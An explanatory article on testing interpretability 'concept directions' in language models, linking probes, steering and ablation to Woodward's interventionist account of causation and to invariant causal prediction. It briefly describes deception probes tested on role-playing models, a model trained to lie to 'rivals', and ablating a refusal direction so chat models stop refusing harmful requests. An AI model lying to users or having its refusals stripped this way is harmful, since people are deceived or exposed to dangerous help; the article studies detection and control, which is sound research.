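# Stability across contexts and causal effect as tests of a language model's concept directions

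## What is claimed when a direction is called a model's concept?

A concept direction is a vector in the space of a language model's internal activity that researchers take to stand for something a person would recognise, such as deception, truth, the language a text is in, or refusal of a request. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, mostly use such a vector in two ways. They measure how far the model's activity on a piece of text lies along it, or they shift the activity along it while the model runs and see what the model writes. They then usually give the vector a name, such as "the truth direction" or "the refusal direction", which can imply much more than the measurements or interventions have established.

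### Activations and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these lists, with each layer drawing partly on information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for each possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta often used in this research, the list has 8,192 entries.

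An activation can be thought of as a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and a direction as an arrow in the same space. The activation's score on a direction is its projection onto the arrow. If the arrow has length one, this is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as its example. If the activation for some input has a large projection onto the direction for furriness, the model, at that layer, represents the input as strongly involving furriness. Inputs about different cats end up near one another because they all score high on furriness, pointy ears and many other such directions.

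Calling a direction a model's concept assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions. The hypothesis grew out of a 2013 observation by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues that the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Much of that work uses the hypothesis to justify its methods without testing it.

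The hypothesis that networks represent features as directions is hard to test because it has a strong and a weak form. The strong form covers every feature a network uses, and it looks false because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weak form covers only some features, so it can't be refuted, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of them. Lee and colleagues prefer that researchers state the claim for a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature mattered in a network trained on games of Othello, where linear probes on the activations could distinguish black stones from white only 62 to 75 percent of the time, but could distinguish "my" stones from "your" stones 99 percent of the time.

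*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept as "any factor of variation that can be changed in isolation". For example, one can switch a sentence from French to English and keep its meaning, or make it about a woman and keep its language. Deception is harder to change in isolation, because researchers often elicit it by instructing the model to lie or by casting it in a role, and the instruction or role then changes along with the deception.

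### Finding a direction and using it

The simplest way to find a direction for a property is difference in means. Researchers run the model on texts that have the property and texts that lack it, and record the activations at a chosen layer and token. The direction is v = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation for texts with the property and μ₀ is the average for texts without it. The usual alternative is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from activations. A linear probe computes the probability of the property as σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the predictions match the labels, and w is then the direction.

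Difference in means and logistic regression can give different directions even on clean data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a dataset in which truth lies along one direction and another feature, which varies independently of truth, lies along a second direction that is not at right angles to the first. Averaging cancels out the other feature, so the difference in means points along truth. A logistic regression probe tilts away from truth because this reduces interference from the other feature and widens the gap between the classes. In the paper's experiments, difference-in-means probes classified about as well as the alternatives, but their directions had more influence on the model's outputs, so the direction that best separates the training data is not necessarily the one that should be called the model's concept.

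Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1.0 is perfect, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks the cases backwards. A probe may score well partly because it has memorised individual words. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, correct for this with control tasks, an older method in which they give every word a random label, train a second probe on those labels, and subtract its score from the first probe's.

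Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the model's activations h as the model runs, h → h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the component of the activations along v, h → h − (v·h)v for a v of length one. The causal effect of the direction is the change in the model's output that such an intervention produces. One can look for that change in the text the model writes or, more finely, in the probabilities it gives to rival continuations, such as the opening words of a refusal and those of a helpful reply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) is the standard example. Ablating one difference-in-means vector largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

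### Three claims under one name

A paper that calls a direction the model's concept of deception may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that a probe can read deception from the activations. A stronger one is that changing the activations along that direction changes what the model does. The strongest is that the direction is the internal variable the model itself uses to process deception.

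Being able to read a feature from a layer's activations does not show that the feature affects the model's output. Later layers may not use it, and *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls representations with no causal connection to the outputs epiphenomenal. Lee and colleagues accordingly split the linear representation hypothesis into a claim about representation formation, that a linear map can recover the feature at some layer, and a claim about representation use, that the computation after that layer depends on the feature. Probes provide evidence about formation, but evidence about use requires an intervention. The two can peak at different depths. In the models that *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) examines, steering generally worked best at an earlier layer than the one where a probe read the property best.

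Influence also comes in degrees. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three models. Many of the directions were stable and readable, and adding them shifted next-token probabilities, but they gave only limited control over the text the models generated. Whether these directions "change behaviour" therefore depends on whether behaviour means next-token probabilities or generated text.

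Showing that a direction influences a model's outputs also does not establish that it is the model's concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) considers a vector that reliably pushes a model towards refusal or politeness. The steering experiment shows how the outputs vary with the strength α, so the vector can be used to control them. Saying that the model "has a refusal variable" is a further claim that the vector corresponds to an internal causal variable mediating the computation for that concept, and the experiment does not settle this. Park and colleagues require a steering vector to change one concept and leave the others alone, which would provide some of the missing evidence. An English-to-French vector that also turned every "she" into "he" would fail this test.

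### An alarm and a control

How strong a claim a developer needs depends on how the direction will be used. Suppose a deception probe monitors a model's activations while the model works and alerts a human when the score passes a threshold. This use requires only the weakest claim, but the claim must hold in conditions the training examples did not cover, especially when a model deceives without being told to. It does not matter whether later layers use the direction. The risk is that the probe relies on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the concept that holds in the training data but not elsewhere.

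In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B while it played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. One probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", reached an AUROC of 0.901 when the true answers came from the default assistant and the false ones from the characters. Its AUROC fell to 0.328 when both kinds of answer appeared under the same character's prompt. A probe could have reached the first score by distinguishing system prompts, without detecting truth at all. In *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind research on misaligned models, deception probes often gave false positives on sarcasm, games that call for only wrong answers, and deceptive lines that the model merely recited or translated.

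A refusal direction that a developer adds to make a model decline dangerous requests serves a different purpose. It has to cause refusals, even of dangerous requests nobody has tried yet, without making the answers to harmless ones worse. It matters little if the same vector turns out to be a mediocre detector of dangerous requests. Explaining the model's behavior requires the strongest claim, for example that the model refused because it classed the request as harmful, or that it gave a false answer while representing the true one. Such an explanation can be wrong even if the vector works well for detection or steering.

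### Three things called invariance

Alarms, controls and explanations all have to survive a change of context, meaning the setting in which a concept appears, such as topic, format, language, role or stage of a conversation. Statisticians call it an environment. Researchers describe a direction that survives such a change as invariant, robust or general, and they use those words for three different findings:

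- **Stable readout:** one fixed direction keeps separating cases with the concept from cases without it when the context changes.
- **Stable estimate:** the same method yields nearly the same direction when someone runs it separately in each context.
- **Stable effect:** intervening on the direction changes behaviour in the same way in each context.

An experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) separates readout from estimate. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model must tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The true bit and the prescribed answer therefore always match with allies and always differ with rivals, so a probe fitted on ally trials alone cannot distinguish the two. Jayabahu tried 14 variants of the system prompt on Llama 3.1 8B and measured how well truth probes fitted on ally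 trials ranked the rival trials. Probes refitted for each variant gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a probe fitted once on a reference prompt and then frozen stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one variant, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

A fixed readout worked reasonably well both before and after the prompt changed, though anyone who saw only the refitted results might have concluded that the change had reversed the model's representation of truth. Frozen directions don't always transfer, however. When Jayabahu applied one to a version of the game in which the model has to infer the bit, its AUROC fell to 0.282 in one model, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

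Comparing two estimates is itself less simple than it looks. In the toy setting of *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), a probe for shape that has seen only red objects transfers to blue ones exactly to the extent that the two shape directions align. The natural measure of alignment is cosine similarity, but in a real model it can mislead. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out that their activations vary along effectively fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. The thousands of remaining dimensions add noise to the cosine and hardly touch the scores. So they weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

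cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) reports that Mahalanobis cosine similarity accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well truth probes transferred between datasets, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56 percent. On general language benchmarks, the ordinary cosine accounted for only 6 percent. Two directions that look unrelated by ordinary cosine may therefore give much the same readout.

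*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives two possible reasons why an estimated direction really does change between contexts. The method may have picked up a feature that merely accompanies the concept in the training contexts, or the model may encode the concept differently in different contexts. Training data in which the feature is not correlated with the concept solve the first problem but not the second. If the model encodes the concept in more than one way, a single direction loses information.

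### A two-coordinate example

Readout, estimate and effect can differ even when an activation has only two numbers, (d, r), where d represents deception and r represents whether the text has the format of a role-play. In the training data, every deceptive text is a role-play and every honest text is ordinary conversation, so deceptive texts are at (1, 1) and honest ones at (−1, −1). Difference in means gives (2, 2), which is the direction (1, 1), and it separates the two groups perfectly. Any direction (a, b) with a + b > 0 also gets an AUROC of 1.0, because it scores deceptive texts at a + b and honest ones at −(a + b). This includes (0, 1), whose score does not depend on d.

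In a new context, deception occurs in ordinary conversation and honesty in role-play, so deceptive texts are at (1, −1) and honest ones at (−1, 1). The direction (1, 1) scores every text at 0, so its AUROC is 0.5, and (0, 1) ranks the texts backwards. Of these three directions, only (1, 0) still ranks them correctly, with scores of 1 and −1. More generally, (a, b) works in the new context if a > b, and in both contexts if a > |b|, which means it must put more weight on deception than on format. Difference in means gives (1, −1) in the new context, at right angles to its earlier estimate, so the estimate is unstable even though a stable readout exists.

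Fitting a direction on texts from both contexts helps. If a share p of the texts in each group comes from the original context, difference in means points along (1, 2p − 1), so an even mixture gives exactly (1, 0). A very uneven mixture helps much less. With p = 0.95, the direction is (1, 0.9), which passes the test a > |b| but scores the new cases at only 0.1 and −0.1. If each coordinate also has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, that direction's AUROC in the new context is about 0.58, while (1, 0) stays above 0.99. Jayabahu found that mixing also helped in a real network, a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that lied on every rival trial after being rewarded for it in training. At the final layer, truth probes fitted on allies scored 0.006 with rivals, while probes fitted on both kinds of speaker scored 1.000, though they also had about twice as many training examples.

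The results so far do not depend on how the model uses the activation. Suppose that the later layers use only r. Adding α(1, 0) changes d but not r, so this direction is stable but has no effect on the output at any strength. Adding α(1, 1) raises r by α in both contexts, so it shifts the behaviour in the same way each time. This vector failed as a reading, but its effect is stable and comes entirely through the role-play format. If a researcher named it "deception" on the training data and then tested the name by steering, both experiments would succeed even though the name is wrong.

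Whether a vector's effect is stable across contexts also depends on the kind of intervention. Steering with (1, 1) has a stable effect, but ablating it does not. Ablation moves a deceptive training text from (1, 1) to (0, 0), which changes r, but it leaves a deceptive text from the new context at (1, −1), because that point has no component along (1, 1).

Jayabahu again reports a roughly comparable result, in a model instructed to deceive rivals. On trials where the bit was 1, steering with the direction fitted on both kinds of speaker moved the share of truthful answers only between 0.365 and 0.524. Steering with the direction fitted on allies, which is a worse measure of truth, moved it between 0.161 and 0.929. The steering gave the same push on every trial, so the result does not show whether either direction changes answers through the concept of truth or simply favours one answer.

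The table sorts directions from the two-coordinate example by whether they can be used to read the concept in both contexts and whether steering along them has any effect. Whether steering has an effect depends on which coordinate the later layers use.

| | Steering changes behaviour | Steering changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Separates deceptive from honest texts in both contexts** | (1, 0), if later layers read d: a candidate for both alarm and control | (1, 0), if later layers read only r: a usable alarm and a useless control |
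| **Fails in the new context** | (1, 1), if later layers read only r: a working lever with a misleading name | (0, 1), if later layers read only d: an artefact of the training data |

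## What do interventionist theories of explanation mean by invariance?

Steering with (1, 1) in the two-coordinate example reliably changes behaviour, but it does so through the role-play format, so the name "deception" is wrong. Philosophers of science have long discussed the same problem with the examples of drug trials and barometers. The most developed treatment is interventionism, a theory of causation and explanation that James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003). It starts from the idea that X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. Much of the theory concerns what the right way is and under what range of changes the relation between X and Y has to hold. Woodward calls a relation invariant under a change if it keeps holding when that change is made.

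### What counts as an intervention

A barometer's needle drops before a storm because low air pressure causes both. Moving the needle by hand does not bring on a storm. But manipulating something and watching what follows is not enough to show what it causes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two reasons. An experimenter might set the needle according to the air pressure, so the needle and storms would stay correlated even though the needle does not cause storms. Patients given an inert drug may also recover because being treated helps them.

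Woodward's 2003 definition, which McCain (2015), in *Interventionism Defended*, quotes in full, rules out both experiments. A variable I, such as the setting of a piece of apparatus, is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch. At some of its values, X depends only on I and no longer on the other things that normally cause it.
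3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X. The placebo effect breaks this condition, because it runs from the treatment to the recovery without passing through the drug.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a path avoiding X. Setting the needle according to the air pressure breaks this condition.

An intervention occurs when I takes a value that actually fixes the value of X. The definition does not mention people, so a natural event can qualify. But many good experiments do not meet the switch condition. If researchers give people random amounts of extra income, each person's total income still depends partly on their wages. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines call this a soft intervention, as opposed to a hard one, which cuts X off from its usual causes.

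### Does adding a vector meet the conditions?

Whether steering counts as an intervention on X depends on what X is. Suppose X is only the activation's score on a unit vector v at one layer. Adding αv raises that score by α and leaves every component orthogonal to v unchanged, so any effect on the output must go through the score. The earlier layers still contribute to the score as before, so steering is a soft intervention. Ablation is a hard intervention because it sets the score to zero whatever the earlier layers computed. The independence condition holds if the researcher fixes α in advance and uses it for every prompt. Adjusting α for each prompt until the model refuses would violate the condition, just as checking the air pressure before setting the needle would.

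Now suppose X is the model's representation of a concept, as the direction's name implies. If the model represents some other feature along a direction u, adding αv changes the score on u by α(u·v). With u·v = 0.3 and α = 8, that score rises by 2.4. If the other feature affects the output independently of the concept, steering can change the output through that feature, so it is not an intervention on the concept. In the two-coordinate example, adding (1, 1) is a clean intervention on the sum d + r but not on d. Similarly, pounding an almond into paste, an example that goes back to John Locke, is a poor way to find out what its colour causes, because pounding changes many of its other properties too.

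A random vector as long as v can serve as a rough control. If it raises refusals as much as v does, the effect probably comes from disturbing the network in any direction. But in a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to u, so this control wouldn't detect v's particular side effect.

If a steering vector is so strong that the model writes gibberish, one could say either that adding it is not an intervention or that it is an intervention for which the causal claim fails. In both cases, the claim holds only for weaker steering. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, discuss similar cases for a rule that predicts a plant's height from the water and fertiliser it gets. Watering with a high-pressure hose damages the plant directly, so it is not an intervention on the amount of water. Pouring a whole season's water on the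 plant on the last day arguably is an intervention, but the rule fails for it. Hitchcock and Woodward think the boundary between such cases is fuzzy and that little depends on it.

### Some invariance is required, and more is better

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) calls a generalisation invariant if "it would continue to hold under a relevant class of changes". These may be interventions on the variables in the generalisation or changes in background conditions, which are everything the generalisation leaves out. Hooke's law, for example, relates the force of a spring to how far it is stretched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives it as an example of narrow invariance, because it holds for moderate stretching but fails once the spring breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds for a much wider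 range of masses and distances, though it also has limits.

For a generalisation to be causal, it must be invariant under at least some testing interventions, meaning that it still holds when they are carried out. A testing intervention sets X to a value for which the generalisation predicts a different Y. A rule that predicts storms from barometer readings fails this requirement, however accurate, because moving the needle never changes the weather. Beyond this minimum, invariance comes in degrees, and a generalisation can have exceptions and still explain.

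Hitchcock and Woodward also suggest that a generalisation should hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values, not just at scattered values. This matters for steering because the actual value of α is zero. A vector that changes refusals only at strengths far beyond the scores the model normally produces may be useful for controlling the model, but it does little to explain why the unsteered model refused.

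Invariance under background changes cannot replace invariance under interventions. Any true generalisation holds under countless background changes, such as a change in the price of tea, but this does not make it explanatory. For example, a barometer may predict storms equally well in every city without causing them.

### Stability, proportionality and specificity

Causal relations that meet the minimum interventionist standard for causation still differ in ways that matter for explanation and control. Woodward (2009) distinguishes stability, proportionality and specificity in *Causation in Biology*.

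Stability is the degree to which a causal relation survives changes in background conditions. The Brains Blog's *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives the example of a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. There, intervening on the genes for skin colour would change whether a person learns to read. This relation is causal but unstable, because it disappears without the racism.

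Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, compares two ways in which Suzy might cause a bottle to break. If she throws a rock at it, the bottle would also have broken had she thrown a little earlier or in slightly different wind. If Billy has promised to throw a rock when she scratches her nose, her scratch also causes the bottle to break, but only if Billy is there and keeps his promise. Steering a language model could work in the second way. Suppose adding a vector makes the model represent the user as angry, and the system prompt contains an instruction to refuse angry users. Adding the vector would cause refusals, but only while that instruction remained in the prompt.

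Proportionality concerns whether the description of the cause contains the right amount of detail. If a pigeon pecks at anything red and is shown a scarlet card, "it pecked because the card was scarlet" is too narrow, since it would also have pecked at a crimson one. Names for directions can also be too narrow or too broad. Suppose researchers find a vector using requests about explosives. "Explosives refusal" is too narrow a name if the vector raises refusals of all harmful requests equally, while "refusal" is too broad if it works only on requests about explosives.

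Specificity has two senses. In one, a cause is specific if many different values of the cause produce many different values of the effect. DNA is specific for RNA in this sense because different DNA sequences yield different RNA sequences. An on-off switch is not very specific, and neither is a steering vector that produces the same stock refusal at every strength above some threshold. In the other sense, a cause is specific if it has only one or a few effects. A vector that makes a model refuse more often but also shortens its answers to harmless questions is less specific in this sense. It still causes refusals, just as smoking causes lung cancer despite also causing other diseases, but it is less useful for controlling refusals.

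### Wider invariance and deeper explanation

According to Hitchcock and Woodward, an explanation is deeper when it answers more questions about how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. They list seven ways in which one generalisation can be more invariant than another. The most fundamental is to include as a variable something the other treats as a background condition. Galileo's law gives the time an object takes to fall from a given height, but it breaks down on Mars or at great heights. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they also predict how the time would change if these were different, and therefore explain the fall more deeply.

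An explanation does not become deeper just by applying to more things. Galileo's law and Boyle's law together cover both falling stones and gases, but they explain a stone's fall no better than Galileo's law alone. Similarly, Hitchcock and Woodward say that finding the same neural circuit in snails and humans does not improve the explanation of what it does in a snail. So finding a refusal direction in twenty more models would not, by itself, deepen the explanation of a refusal in the first model. We would learn more by finding out which features of the prompt make that model's direction stop working.

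### Objections to the theory

The oldest objection is that the theory is circular, since it explains causation in terms of interventions and then defines interventions in terms of causation. Woodward accepts that the theory does not reduce causation to something non-causal. But one can decide whether I is an intervention on X without knowing whether X causes Y. This requires knowing only about other causal relations, such as whether I affects Y by a side path. If one had to know already whether X causes Y, experiments could not teach anyone about causes. McCain also reports a worry about regress from Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science. Finding out whether I has side paths seems to require an intervention on I, and so on without end. For language models, the regress is less troubling at the start of the chain, because the researcher writes the code that adds the vector and knows what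 determines α, but the side paths inside the network remain unknown.

Strevens's main objection is that Woodward's 2003 definition makes causation relative to the variables a researcher lists. Suppose an experimenter gets people to drink more water by feeding them salty food, and their rate of heart disease rises. Strevens argues that if the list contains only salt, water and heart disease, the salt counts as an intervention on water drinking, so water counts as a cause of heart disease. If the list also includes hardening of the arteries, water no longer counts as a cause. Woodward replied in 2008 that X causes Y, without qualification, if it counts as a cause relative to some set of variables. Strevens answered that this fails if adding variables can remove a cause.

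McCain defends Woodward by arguing that the salt was never an intervention on water drinking, even relative to the short list of variables, because one could keep people's water fixed, vary their salt and still see heart disease change. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) instead defends the relativity. McCain's reply seems right about what causes what, but an experimenter who never thought of varying the salt separately would still miss the mistake. A vector that carries several features is much like the salty food. In principle, one can check it the same way, by holding the score for the supposed concept fixed, adding the rest of the vector and seeing whether the output still changes. In the two-coordinate example where later layers use only r, adding (0, 1) changes the output without changing d, which shows that the vector was misnamed.

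The choice of variables causes trouble for the theory of explanation too. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that interventionism cannot account for why people often explain events well by citing a criminal's anger or rising interest rates. If the best explanation answers the most questions about what would have been different, a description of every particle should always be the best. Franklin-Hall argues that adding proportionality or stability does not repair the theory, which still selects explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are almost empty. Woodward has more recently responded that a coarse variable can make finer ones irrelevant, or nearly so. For example, once one knows a gas's temperature and pressure, the details of its molecules add almost nothing about some of its behaviour. A similar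 test for a refusal direction would hold the score on it fixed and check whether other changes to the 8,192 numbers hardly affect refusals. This is a demanding test, and steering along the direction does not perform it.

Nancy Cartwright objects that interventionists mistake one method of testing causal claims for the meaning of causation, and so don't apply the concept where nobody can carry out the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the theory concerns what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone can perform it, and that observational data can also support such claims. Cartwright also objects that the theory has only one criterion for causation, when different causal claims may call for different ones. The encyclopedia accepts that there is only one criterion but finds no uncontroversial case in which another gives a better answer.

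Strevens's own theory, the kairetic account, differs from Woodward's on some cases. Strevens starts with a detailed description of an event's physical causes and removes whatever made no difference to whether the event happened. The remaining description must be cohesive, meaning that the processes it covers are physically similar. If a vector raised refusals equally in two contexts but through quite different computations, Woodward's account would count this as one stable relation. One could object, by analogy with Strevens's requirement, that this treats two explanations as one.

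Choosing the range of background conditions is also difficult. No causal relation holds under every change, and Woodward (2006) suggests giving more weight to changes that are not too far from actual circumstances, or that are most relevant or important. This leaves much to judgement, but because stability comes in degrees, a researcher can report where a relation holds and where it fails. For a steering vector, an obvious range to test is the contexts in which a developer plans to use the model.

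### An invented example with three contexts

Suppose a researcher adds the same vector v at the same strength in three contexts and measures the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses. The numbers here are invented; measured results belong to a later section. Woodward defines a causal effect relative to background circumstances B, and for steering the definition becomes:

effect in B = P(refusal | v added, B) − P(refusal | v not added, B)

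| Context | Invented effect on the refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Customer service | +0.40 |
| Coding help | +0.35 |
| Fiction writing | −0.10 |

If the steering meets the conditions on an intervention, then on Woodward's account the researcher can claim that the score on v affects refusal in all three contexts, since a negative effect also counts. The researcher can also claim that adding v at this strength raises refusals by roughly similar amounts in customer service and coding help, but not that adding v raises refusals in general. The average effect, about +0.22, does not describe any of the three contexts, and a developer who relied on it would make the model less safe when writing fiction. Testing a single strength also shows little about the range of interventions over which the relation holds, so the researcher would need to try several values of α.

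A deeper explanation would identify what reverses the effect. Let F be 1 if the request has a fictional frame and 0 otherwise. The formula 0.375 − 0.475F then gives the average of the two positive effects when F is 0 and the negative effect when F is 1. This only redescribes the data until it is tested. The researcher could test it by presenting the same requests with and without a fictional frame. If the effect reverses, the formula includes a former background condition as a variable, much as Newton's account did for Galileo's law. If it does not, something else about the fiction prompts, such as their length, is responsible.

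The negative effect might also be the sum of two opposing effects. For example, v might raise refusals by 0.35 through one path and lower them by 0.45 through another. Woodward distinguishes a cause's total effect from its effect along a particular path, which one can measure by holding fixed the variables on the other paths. Opposing effects could cancel exactly, so a total effect of zero in some context would not prove that v plays no part in the model's computation there.

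None of these conclusions depends on whether v can be used to detect dangerous requests. Suppose the score on v separated dangerous requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.95 in customer service and 0.5 in the other two contexts. Woodward's account would justify the same claims about steering, because a stable causal claim requires a stable effect but not a stable readout. By contrast, invariant causal prediction is a statistical method that infers causes from predictions that remain stable across environments.

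## What does invariant causal prediction prove, and does it apply to activations?

One way to test whether X causes Y is to change X and see what happens to Y. Often nobody can run that experiment, but invariant causal prediction can infer causes from data collected in several settings with different conditions. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) bases the method on a familiar property of causal relations. If someone changes other variables without intervening directly on the target, the distribution of the target given all its direct causes stays the same. A prediction that uses effects of the target, or only some of its causes, may change. The method therefore looks for sets of predictors whose relation to the target is the same in every setting.

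### The procedure and its guarantee

An environment is a block of data collected under one set of conditions. In one application, Peters and colleagues study the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. The first environment contains 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the second contains strains that each lack one gene. The researcher has to say which samples belong to which environment, but doesn't need to know which variables the change of conditions affected.

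In the linear version, the method assumes that some set S* of the predictors satisfies

Y = μ + Xγ* + ε

in every environment, where the coefficients γ* are zero for predictors outside S*. The noise ε has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the predictors in S*. The predictors themselves can have any distribution in any environment. The direct causes of Y form such a set as long as no environment involves an intervention on Y and no unmeasured variable influences both Y and its causes. The procedure has three steps:

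1. For every subset of the predictors, including the empty set, test whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all environments. In the linear case, this means comparing the regression slopes and the variance of what the regression leaves unexplained.
2. Accept each subset that the test does not reject.
3. Return the intersection of the accepted subsets, which contains only the variables that appear in all of them.

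The third step is necessary because several subsets can pass. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) proves that, under two conditions on the environments, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all direct causes of Y and nothing downstream of Y. A passing set can therefore include irrelevant variables, but the smallest one is the set of direct causes.

If each test rejects a truly invariant set with probability at most α, then the returned set Ŝ satisfies

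P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

If the test accepts S*, then S* is one of the sets in the intersection, so the intersection cannot contain anything outside S*. The method can therefore return a false cause only if the test wrongly rejects S*, which happens with probability at most α. Errors on other subsets cannot add a false cause when S* is accepted, so the guarantee needs no correction for the number of subsets tested.

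This guarantee limits false selections but not omissions, so selecting no variables always satisfies it. Peters and colleagues compared invariant causal prediction with six alternatives on 100 randomly generated linear systems. With α = 0.05, it kept the rate of false selections at or below about 5 percent, while every alternative reached 40 percent or more on some systems. But it was the best method for finding the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 systems, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

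### A worked example with one cause and one effect

Let X1 cause Y, and let Y cause X2:

Y = X1 + noise of variance 1, X2 = Y + e

X1 and e both have variance 1 in the first environment and variance 4 in the second. The variance of Y is then 1 + 1 = 2 in the first environment and 4 + 1 = 5 in the second. The slope of Y on X2 is the variance of Y divided by the variance of X2, so it changes from 2/3 to 5/9. Similar calculations give the other entries. The residual variance is the part of Y's variance that the predictors leave unexplained.

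| Predictors | First environment | Second environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Residual variance 2 | Residual variance 5 | Rejected |
| X1 | Slope 1, residual variance 1 | Slope 1, residual variance 1 | Accepted |
| X2 | Slope 2/3, residual variance 2/3 | Slope 5/9, residual variance 20/9 | Rejected |
| X1 and X2 | Slopes 1/2 and 1/2, residual variance 1/2 | Slopes 4/5 and 1/5, residual variance 4/5 | Rejected |

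Only X1 remains, so the method correctly returns X1. In the first environment, X2, an effect of Y, predicts Y better than its cause X1 does, and the two together predict it best. A researcher with data from only that environment would have good statistical reasons to use X2.

The result depends on what varies between environments. Suppose the variance of e still rises from 1 to 4, but the variance of X1 stays at 1. Then Y has variance 2 in both environments, so the test accepts the empty set as well as the set containing X1. The intersection of these sets is empty, so the method doesn't identify X1 as a cause of Y, even though it is one.

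Suppose instead that the variance of X1 rises to 4 and that of e stays at 1. The test accepts X1 alone and also X1 and X2 together, because with both predictors the slopes and the residual variance are all 1/2 in both environments. The intersection is again X1, which is correct. But a researcher who chose the accepted set with the smallest error would use X2 as well, and that predictor would fail in an environment where e varied more. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives the general condition, which is that the environments must differ enough for the invariance to break when a true predictor is left out or a spurious one is added. Similarly, a probe may have worked in every context so far only because none of them varied the feature that would make it fail.

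### What the guarantee requires

Suppose we also intervene on the target in the second environment of the original example, so that the noise in Y has variance 4. Every variance is now four times its value in the first environment, so all the slopes match, but no set passes because the residual variances differ. The method returns no variables, which is a harmless failure. The failure is more serious if the test rejects the true causes and accepts a set that contains other variables. Peters and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the returned variables are still at least indirect causes of Y. They also suggest a looser test for when interventions on the target are rare, which accepts a set if it is invariant in all but a few environments.

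Researchers also cannot define environments by the target or by anything the target affects. For example, if they study refusal and sort prompts into contexts by how apologetic the model's replies were, they have already selected on refusal. The relation between refusal and its causes can then differ between contexts even though the model works the same way in each.

### Invariant risk minimization

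Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful variables. A photograph consists of pixels, and no single pixel causes anyone to call the animal a cow. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) therefore propose learning the variables too. They imagine a network trained on cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, which then fails to recognise a cow on a beach. If 80 percent of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90 percent in another's, the relation between grass and cows varies, which could reveal that grass is the wrong feature.

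Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, looks for a representation of the input on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. The practical version, called IRMv1, trains a predictor Φ to minimise

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² at w = 1 ]

where Rᵉ is the average error in environment e and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error in that environment.

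In the worked example with squared error, X1 and the constant prediction 0 are the only linear predictors with zero penalty in both environments. The predictor (2/3)X2 has zero penalty in the first environment, where 2/3 is the best slope, but a penalty of 16/9 in the second, where that slope is too steep. The constant has a much larger error than X1, so weighting the penalty heavily selects X1, as invariant causal prediction does.

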